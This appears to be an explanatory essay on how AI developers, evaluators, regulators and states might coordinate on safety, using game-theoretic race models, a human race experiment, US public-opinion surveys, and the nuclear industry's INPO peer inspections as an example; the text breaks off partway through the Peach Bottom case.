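# Trusted institutions and responsible AI development: how developers, regulators and states might coordinate

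## What the proposal says and what problem it answers

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, known in AI policy as frontier developers, compete hard, and much of AI governance concerns how to keep that competition from making their models more dangerous. One proposal is for developers, the organisations that test their models, regulators and states to coordinate by each committing to responsible practice. Each would keep its commitments because it had good enough reason to believe that the others would keep theirs.

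The proposal relies on trusted institutions, meaning bodies whose commitments or findings others are willing to act on because those bodies are competent, independent enough and open to checking. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the reasoning behind it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define responsible development as testing a system for safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails. Their standard is that most people would consider the risks tolerable and that the risk estimates rest on acceptable evidence.

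### Why a careful company might fall behind

According to Askell and colleagues, responsible development takes money and time for data collection, testing, research into social effects and, in some cases, new technical research to make a system reliably safe. A company may also have to make its product worse, for example by capping the speed of its self-driving cars, or give up revenue, for example by refusing to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. It may never recover these costs through higher sales and avoided lawsuits.

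Skimping also harms people who neither built nor bought the system. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts them far more than the court that bought it. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and a company that does not bear them has too little reason to prevent them.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each wants to place as high as it can in the race. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others now have a reason to cut testing too. Once they all have, their expected places are about the same as if they had all been careful, but every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. It is a collective action problem because the companies would all be better off if they all kept up their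 testing, but each has a reason to cut its own. A company that benefits from others' restraint without showing any itself is a free rider, and every company in this race has a motive to be one.

At least one company has reasoned this way in public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the required protections were not ready in time. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the company's main justification was that a developer that slowed down while others carried on would fall behind, and less responsible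 developers could take the lead.

The episode is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not match its protections, Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and the company kept its existing protections. Still, the policy remains linked to rivals' conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

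All of this assumes that a company gains a good deal by being first. The first company may hold patents or secrets, make it hard for customers to switch, and get to scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. But a later company can copy the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and some scholars of business strategy think that latecomers often do better on balance. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may have no first-mover advantage, and say their paper analyses the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the advantage is at least moderate. Companies face the same pressure in a permanent contest to stay ahead as in a race with an end, provided that several are competing and none has an entrenched lead.

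Most of the case for coordinating depends on the assumption that the prize for coming first is large. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), removing the contest to be first closes over ninety percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between labs that race and labs that coordinate, though the figure depends on how the model is calibrated.

### Why markets, courts and regulators may not be enough

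Drug companies also care about getting to market quickly, but they do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability, customers and self-regulation (rules an industry writes for its own members and applies to them) have together made safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. They argue that each of these forces is weaker in AI.

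A market rewards safety when buyers can recognise it, but buyers of AI mostly cannot. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a single failure might be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge their own systems, since nobody can yet fully explain how a neural network reaches its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes much the same situation seven years later. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot build their own copy to check.

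Markets may do better with ordinary mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells several competing firms access to a language model, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. Bad advice from the chatbot costs an agency money, and competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still spend too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy deliberately limits the model to lower-impact errors, so its partly reassuring result does not extend to catastrophic risks.

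Liability law has trouble with harms that nobody can trace. When a developer trains a model, another company builds an application on it, a third deploys it and a customer uses it, a victim may be unable to show whose decision caused the damage. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for any lawsuit. Others may be so large that the company responsible could not pay for all the damage, so it has reason to give them too little weight.

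Regulation is difficult because the officials who write it need a detailed grasp of the technology, companies can move to another country, and major legislation takes years while the best models improve from month to month. When Askell and colleagues wrote, hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. Since then, as Williams and Freund note, developers' own safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The complaint that rules do not exist is therefore out of date, but the complaints about speed and borders still apply.

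### A chain of claims

If being careful would put any company acting alone at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for companies to coordinate. That works only if several conditions hold at once.

A critical mass of institutions has to commit. This is the smallest number or share of participants at which joining is worthwhile or the coalition achieves its purpose. If only two of six developers are careful, they may lose the market to the other four.

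Others have to be able to check voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. A rival has little reason to risk its position on a promise it cannot verify. Askell and colleagues point to the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, where some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to agree to strict rules.

Outsiders must not be able to undo the effect of the members' restraint. A company that never joined can catch up while members hold back, and a country with looser rules can attract the work that others have given up.

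Members also have to stay when membership becomes a burden. Anthropic's pause commitment lasted two years and five months. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

A failure in any one part is enough to undermine coordination. It achieves little if every developer in the world joins but nobody can tell who is cheating, or if inspections are flawless but cover only a few companies far from the frontier.

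Each party to the proposal can contribute something different. Developers can publish commitments specific enough that a breach would be clear, and let outsiders check whether they have kept them. Outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that examine its models or safety practices, can supply findings that competitors and officials would not accept from the developer itself. Regulators can bind companies that made no voluntary commitments and punish companies that fail to meet their obligations. States can agree on common minimum rules so that a company gains nothing by moving to another country.

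Regulators may matter even where an industry polices itself. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit American nuclear plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a federal regulator with the power to impose sanctions backs it. That regulator is an example of a regulatory backstop, a public authority that can step in with legal force when self-regulation fails.

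Antitrust law also limits what developers may do together by forbidding competitors to agree to limit competition, for instance by restricting output. It exists because some collective action problems between companies are good for everyone else. In a price war, each seller would be better off if all of them kept prices high, and customers benefit when the sellers fail to do so. Askell and colleagues therefore stress that companies can cooperate on safety by agreeing on a minimum investment in it, while still competing on research and products. An agreement to slow down research would be closer to what the law forbids.

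### When cooperating pays

Askell and colleagues model the developer's choice as a two-player game. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and defects if it lets that investment drop. Each cell of the table gives the expected payoff to Company 1, then to Company 2.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 cooperates | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ |
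| Company 1 defects | c₁, c₂ | d₁, d₂ |

Take Company 1 and drop the subscripts. It receives a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other defects, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. Let p be the probability, in Company 1's own estimation, that Company 2 will cooperate. Company 1 then does better by cooperating when

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The left side is Company 1's expected payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its expected payoff from defecting. Company 2 makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and its own estimate, q, of how likely Company 1 is to cooperate. The two companies are in a collective action problem when neither has reason to cooperate although both would prefer a to d.

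Five factors follow from the inequality, one for each quantity in it. Their names come from the paper, and the right-hand column gives one way to bring each about.

| Factor | Change | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A developer opens its safety work to outsiders |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint research makes careful work cheaper |
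| Low advantage | c falls | Regulators fine a company that cuts corners |
| Shared downside | d falls | Lawsuits follow when everyone cuts corners |

(A footnote in the paper swaps b and c when it restates the factors. The inequality gives the right directions.)

With the illustrative values a = 6, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 2, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 8p + 2(1−p), or 6p + 2. Defecting is worth 2 more whatever the value of p, so a company that is certain its rival will cooperate will defect just as readily as one that expects its rival to defect. Both companies end up with 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. Building trust alone would not change this outcome.

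If an auditor inspects both companies and publishes its findings, a company caught cutting corners loses customers, and c falls from 8 to 4. Cooperating is still worth 6p, but defecting is now worth only 4p + 2(1−p), or 2p + 2. Cooperating is therefore better once p exceeds 1/2, so trust now affects the choice. If the companies also share their safety research, a company that cooperates alone loses less, and b rises from 0 to 1. Cooperating is then worth 5p + 1 and is better once p exceeds 1/3. In general, when a is larger than c and d is larger than b, cooperating is better once p exceeds (d−b) / [(a−c) + (d−b)]. Widening the gap between a and c, or narrowing the gap between d and b, lowers the amount of trust that cooperation requires.

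A greater shared downside, meaning a worse outcome when both companies are reckless, produces restraint on both sides only if the reward for defecting also shrinks. Suppose d falls from 2 to −2 and the other original numbers stay the same. Defecting is then worth 8p − 2(1−p), or 10p − 2, and cooperating beats it only when p is below 1/2. The company therefore holds back when it expects its rival to be reckless and presses ahead when it expects its rival to be careful. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game. Askell and colleagues rightly exclude such games from their claim that trust helps, since more trust here makes a company less careful.

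They acknowledge that the table is a simplification. Real companies cooperate to some degree, can defect without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Modelling a single round probably also makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other for years can reward restraint and respond to a breach. Whether a rival will respond in kind then matters more than whether it is trustworthy in general.

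Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from the five factors. The first is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can wait or that the companies' interests conflict more than they really do. The second is joint research on shared problems, within the limits of antitrust law, such as verifying what AI systems can do and creating common benchmarks and shared datasets for safety work. Third, they want developers to open more of their work to oversight, for example by explaining release decisions or letting visitors into the laboratory. They recommend doing this in small reciprocal steps so that neither side can ever gain much by cheating on the next one. Finally, they would add to existing rewards and penalties through praise and criticism, money, legal sanctions, or early access to the newest computing hardware for companies that behave well. They expect such incentives,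 if well designed, to improve all five factors at once. They deduce the four strategies from a two-by-two table and don't test them, so case studies are needed to find out whether real industries behave like the table.

### Trust between rivals and trust from the public

In the inequality, trust means only p, one competitor's estimate of the probability that another will cooperate. Public trust is about whether people believe the companies and officials who tell them that a product is safe. It affects the game indirectly, through what people buy and whom they vote for, and those choices change a and c much more than p.

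In the United States this second kind of trust is scarce. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February. In it, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of the present overseers evidently does not turn people against oversight, since 86 percent in the same poll wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

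Whether people favor the government or AI companies depends on the question. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 49 percent of respondents said the government should generally have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 16 percent said the companies should, and the rest were unsure. Yet in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, AI companies ranked above the federal government when people were asked whom they trust to use AI responsibly, though both had more detractors than supporters. People may well want the government to settle disputes over AI safety without wanting it to use AI itself.

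The two kinds of trust can even conflict. When developers rely on one another's promises and then draft common rules, outsiders may see an industry protecting itself. In a Verasight survey, 43 percent of respondents thought the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, while 9 percent thought they mainly protected the public.

That suspicion gives outside parties a role that developers cannot fill among themselves, and some evidence suggests that Americans would accept a mixed body. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business more often than the US government or private firms alone. The most common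 answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options.

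## When would rivals hold back? Models and an experiment

Askell and colleagues' table has two companies and a single round. More than two companies train frontier models, which makes restraint harder to organise. But each can also watch the others for years and respond to what they do, which can make restraint easier to organise.

### How many participants are enough

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies choices in which each person either accepts a rule or stays out, and everyone's payoff depends on how many accept. Many ice hockey players then wore no helmet. One player called this foolish but said he went without because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

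Suppose six developers can each join a safety agreement. In this illustration, each member loses 5 units of payoff by joining and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2. With m members, each member ends up with 2m − 5 and each outsider with 2m.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | – |

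A coalition needs at least three members for them to do better than if nobody had joined, even if everyone else stays out. Schelling calls this minimum k. But a member that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2, so it always gains 3 by leaving. If one of three members leaves, its payoff rises from 1 to 4, while the other two fall to −1 and would do better to leave too. Reaching k therefore isn't enough to hold the coalition together. Members also need an enforceable contract, or payoffs that make membership more attractive as the coalition grows.

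Suppose each member also withholds from outsiders something worth 1 to each outsider, such as access to its safety research. An outsider facing m members now gets m instead of 2m. A coalition of three still falls apart, because a member gets 1 by staying and 2 by leaving. In a coalition of five, a member gets 5 by staying and 4 by leaving, so nobody leaves, and the sixth developer gains by joining. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which every developer joins and one in which none does. Critical mass can therefore mean the size at which a coalition starts to benefit its members, which is three here, or the size at which it sustains itself, which is five.

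In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a penalty of this kind. An intermediary would arrange for AI companies to share computing power and data, charge them a fee that pays for safety research, and exclude any company that bypassed it. Kapelko acknowledges that the threat of exclusion is weak until enough companies take part. The scheme also backfires if the research it funds speeds up capabilities more than it improves safety.

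A coalition can also be too large to attract the remaining players as a group. In the original example, once three developers have joined, the three outsiders get 6 each and would get 7 each if they all joined together. Once a fourth has joined, the two remaining outsiders get 8 each and would get only 7 each if both joined, so they do better by staying out.

The subject of an agreement determines whether the number of members or the number of outsiders matters more. If shipowners want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to spread the cost, however many others use the light for free. If whalers want to protect the stock of whales, enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless, no matter how many others hold back. Schelling also imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail a third of the time, 30 of their vessels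 and the 10 others just fit. With 120 owners, all of them would have to agree.

A few developers can pay for joint safety research and still come out ahead, as with the lighthouse. Slowing the growth of capabilities is more like limiting whaling, because if the danger comes from the most capable model in existence, a single developer outside the agreement can cause it.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

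In early models of AI races, developers choose their level of caution only once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. A more surprising result is that the danger can also increase when the teams know more about each other. But because each team chooses only once, it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

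*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can do that. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

At every moment each firm chooses a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. Its capability A is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. D is the distance by which the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, and it determines the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster arrives:

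λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in risk at the threshold, and φ(D) is the part of the risk that can grow with distance. Firms that move along the threshold at speed g run no risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Firm 1 wants to maximise

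V₁ = ∫₀^∞ exp(−rt − Λₜ) · exp(αA₁ₜ − βA₂ₜ) dt

where r is the rate at which it discounts future profits and Λₜ is the total hazard accumulated by time t, so that exp(−Λₜ) is the probability that no disaster has happened yet. The formula contains no prize for finishing first. Any pressure to race comes from wanting to be ahead of the rival and from the growth that development brings.

The hazard can keep rising during a race, which makes racing awkward to compare with pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing just as valuable as it is under the changing one. If R is the value of both firms racing forever from the threshold, per unit of current profit, then

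effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

Each firm's profit grows at rate α − β if both race and at rate g(α − β) if both move along the threshold. Pacing therefore costs a firm (1−g)(α−β) in growth and spares it the effective hazard. The plan that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by departing from it alone, when

effective hazard ≥ (1−g)(α−β)

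With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05 per unit of time.

The pacing profile also covers firms that are not level with each other or with the threshold. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it when the leader benefits from waiting. Tied firms race if they are below the threshold, stay at it once they reach it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to disaster in the meantime. So even when the hazard is high enough for pacing, the firms have to start before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

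Whether racing is an equilibrium depends on a higher cutoff, (1−g)α. The middle column below uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which are again only illustrative.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which of the two plans is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

The higher cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1−g)α in growth, because its rival no longer slows down in return. At an effective hazard of 0.1, the leader would give up 0.15 to avoid 0.1, so it keeps racing. Yet both firms would be better off if both paced. With a discount rate of 0.2, pacing together is worth 6.67 times current profit to each firm, while racing together is worth 5 times. Trust matters most here, since each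 firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Even a small loss from slowing down alone can keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less, by first slowing down until the rival catches up.

A hazard in the lowest range is low only relative to the growth in profits. If the time unit is a year, a constant hazard of 0.04 means roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, and in the example both firms would still prefer to race. No amount of trust between them would help, because each firm can secure at least the value of racing by choosing to race.

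Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety work, g, comes to the firms' top speed of 1. As g approaches 1, a firm that slows to g gives up less growth but also avoids less risk, because a racing firm would pull away from the threshold more slowly.

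This result depends on the risk rising gradually. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the threshold, faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs and leaves the hazard unchanged. With g = 0.9 and the same α and β, the cutoffs are 0.01 and 0.03. A fixed hazard of 0.1, which allowed both racing and pacing when g was 0.5, now allows only pacing.

### Hidden progress and slow news

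The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capabilities immediately, but in practice developers have unreleased internal models. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of (1−g)L before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it cannot close the gap.

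Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the higher one it can survive any lag. In between, when the threat of a race keeps firms in line, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example with g = 0.5 and a fixed hazard, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 4 time units when the hazard is 0.1, but only about 0.7 when the hazard is 0.06. If the unit is a year, the firms could tolerate about four years of secrecy in the first case and about eight months in the second. The limit is shorter in the second case because pacing is only slightly better than racing there.

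Firms might therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with ongoing access to a developer's internal systems. Their model probably understates the case for an embedded evaluator, because it treats hidden AI systems as harmless until the firm deploys them.

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied firms that can stop developing but never start again. If the risk eventually outweighs the gain from being ahead, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at or before a definite level of capability. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to disaster in the meantime. If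 the delay is long enough, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

The same paper also considers firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. At low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. At high trust, the chance that two firms willing to stop will still race forever becomes small.

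At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, but the technology is so dangerous that even this can be enough for both to stop. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes 3 time units on average to arrive. At 1 unit, racing is the only equilibrium, and at half a unit, stopping together is an equilibrium again. When news is fairly quick, a firm loses little by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so each waits for the other, but very quick news makes it safe enough to stop first.

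### The assumptions that matter most

Firms in these models hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* they have no other reason to. A harm that fell on the public but left both companies in business would not count towards the hazard, so the firms would not slow down to avoid it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

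The pacing model also has only two firms. Since the most capable firm alone determines the risk, a third firm that never slowed down would eventually set the risk for everyone, and the other two would gain no safety from their restraint. This is the most severe form of Schelling's whaling problem. But adding firms does not always prevent restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument that the race ends at a definite level extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. Each firm that stops leaves one fewer in the race, until the last has no reason to go on alone. The argument no longer holds if one of the firms is indifferent to the danger.

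Both firms also know where the safety threshold is and agree on the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about both. In the example with g = 0.5, a firm that put the effective hazard at 0.03 would want to race, while a rival that put it at 0.1 would want both firms to pace. Better evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as better evidence about the rival. Finally, the firms cannot change how fast safety advances, so neither can escape the dilemma by spending more on safety research.

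### People playing a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. The 338 in the main analysis had a mean age of 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each for the round, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.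 The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a risk only for a player who won or tied, who could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which strategies would be stable if players could only be always safe or always unsafe. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. If one of them switches to always unsafe, that player wins outright and gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 units unless there is a setback. Switching no longer raises that player's expected total once the maximum risk passes 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.51.

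Two players who are always unsafe get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 units each if they avoid a setback. If one switches to always safe, it loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Unsafe play therefore remains stable until the maximum risk passes 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.92. Between 0.51 and 0.92, both safe and unsafe play are stable, much as racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

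These thresholds no longer hold if players can respond to each other. A player who starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe player, at almost no risk, so always playing safe is unstable at all three risk levels in the experiment. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han considered, only starting safe and then copying the opponent is stable at 90 percent risk. Two players who both do this stay safe throughout.

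Real participants were far less careful. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent, 56 percent when it was 60 percent and 64 percent when it was 10 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

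The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. That estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis excludes the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated relationship is reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose unsafely again. These results are therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

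Participants responded more clearly to what the opponent had just done. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. But this effect was weaker in the regression planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance for players who had just been safe themselves. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

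Participants could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Developers rarely know that much about each other. Even with this information, more than half of the participants' choices were unsafe. But a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so participants had no reason to fear their rival's recklessness except that it might help the rival win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, restraint is worthwhile because the danger is shared.

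## Nuclear plant operators who inspect each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end both their profits. American power companies came to see themselves in much the same position after March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated and damaged its fuel. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a not-for-profit company that inspects their plants and helps them to run better. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to INPO's own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

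*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident. Its title describes the companies' predicament, in which a careful operator could lose its business through an accident at somebody else's plant, because the public and politicians would turn against nuclear power as a whole. Such a reaction followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to give it up altogether, as Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

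Operators who share a danger are still tempted to free ride by skimping on maintenance. INPO's founders dealt with this partly by bringing in every operator. In a Stanford talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, former INPO head James Ellis (2015) credits their success in doing so to a common crisis, a single strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. No law requires a utility to join, but INPO never had to recruit a critical mass one member at a time.

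### How the inspections work

INPO has about 305 permanent employees and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues. Utilities lend it about 70 more people for 18 to 24 months at a time. It also expected about 650 people from the industry to join shorter assignments, such as plant inspections, in 2025. These visitors know what a well-run plant looks like because they work in one, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

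A full review usually brings 18 to 25 specialists to a plant. They put the control room crew through simulated emergencies, watch maintenance and refuelling where they can, and examine everything from water chemistry to the behaviour of senior managers. They judge the plant against standards that INPO wrote with its members, which Ellis compares to an open-book quiz. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. A smaller team returns about two years later.

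Since 2014 INPO has also followed each plant's data between visits, and station managers now receive an updated assessment twice a quarter. INPO's Jeff Place said that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category that needs the least attention (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The goal is 90 percent by 2030.

Much of the pressure on a weak plant comes from the chief executives of other operators. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that the executives met several times a year and had to attend a meeting on INPO's evaluations, and that those with poorly performing plants had to explain themselves to the rest. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

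INPO's members may not share its reports with outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if the reports became public. That is probably right, but the confidentiality means that INPO creates trust between operators while giving the public little information to judge plants by; people who live near a plant, for example, cannot look up its score.

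Outsiders have more say in judging training. An accrediting board decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of a plant's training programmes, and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. A panel of five makes each decision, and three of its members do not work for a nuclear utility. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way of meeting its own training rule and checks the process every year.

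Members must also report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, the most urgent within six business days. INPO looks for patterns in these reports and sends out warnings in four classes. Every member must act on the recommendations in the top two classes, and inspectors later check whether each plant's response worked. An operator can therefore learn from a valve failure at another plant before its own valve fails.

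INPO's inspections affect the insurance premiums of many utilities. These utilities belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a collective insurer, and have instructed INPO to send it their evaluation reports. In Askell and colleagues' table, the effect on premiums lowers c, the reward for cutting corners while others are careful, before any accident has happened.

If a company still refuses to act, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and as a last step INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, but the NRC can do both. If a company doesn't report a breach of federal rules, INPO will make sure the NRC learns of it. The NRC inspects for compliance with those rules, while INPO inspects for performance well above them. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for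 Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference discussion held in March, the regulator's Michael King said that INPO had at times spotted a plant's decline before the NRC did, while the plant was still meeting every requirement.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how far INPO could push an operator. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply.

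In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's top two executives that they were worried about supervision, accountability and "culture". They returned a year later, ahead of the normal schedule, and gave the plant a 5, the worst score. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were unacceptably low. Management was so defensive at the January 1986 meeting that Pate sent a special letter about it. In April he went to Philadelphia to raise a recent error with the reactor's control rods.

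The NRC was making no more progress than INPO. Its own assessment in June 1986 criticised management in similar terms, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November. INPO's next inspection, in October 1986, found some improvement and raised the score to 4.

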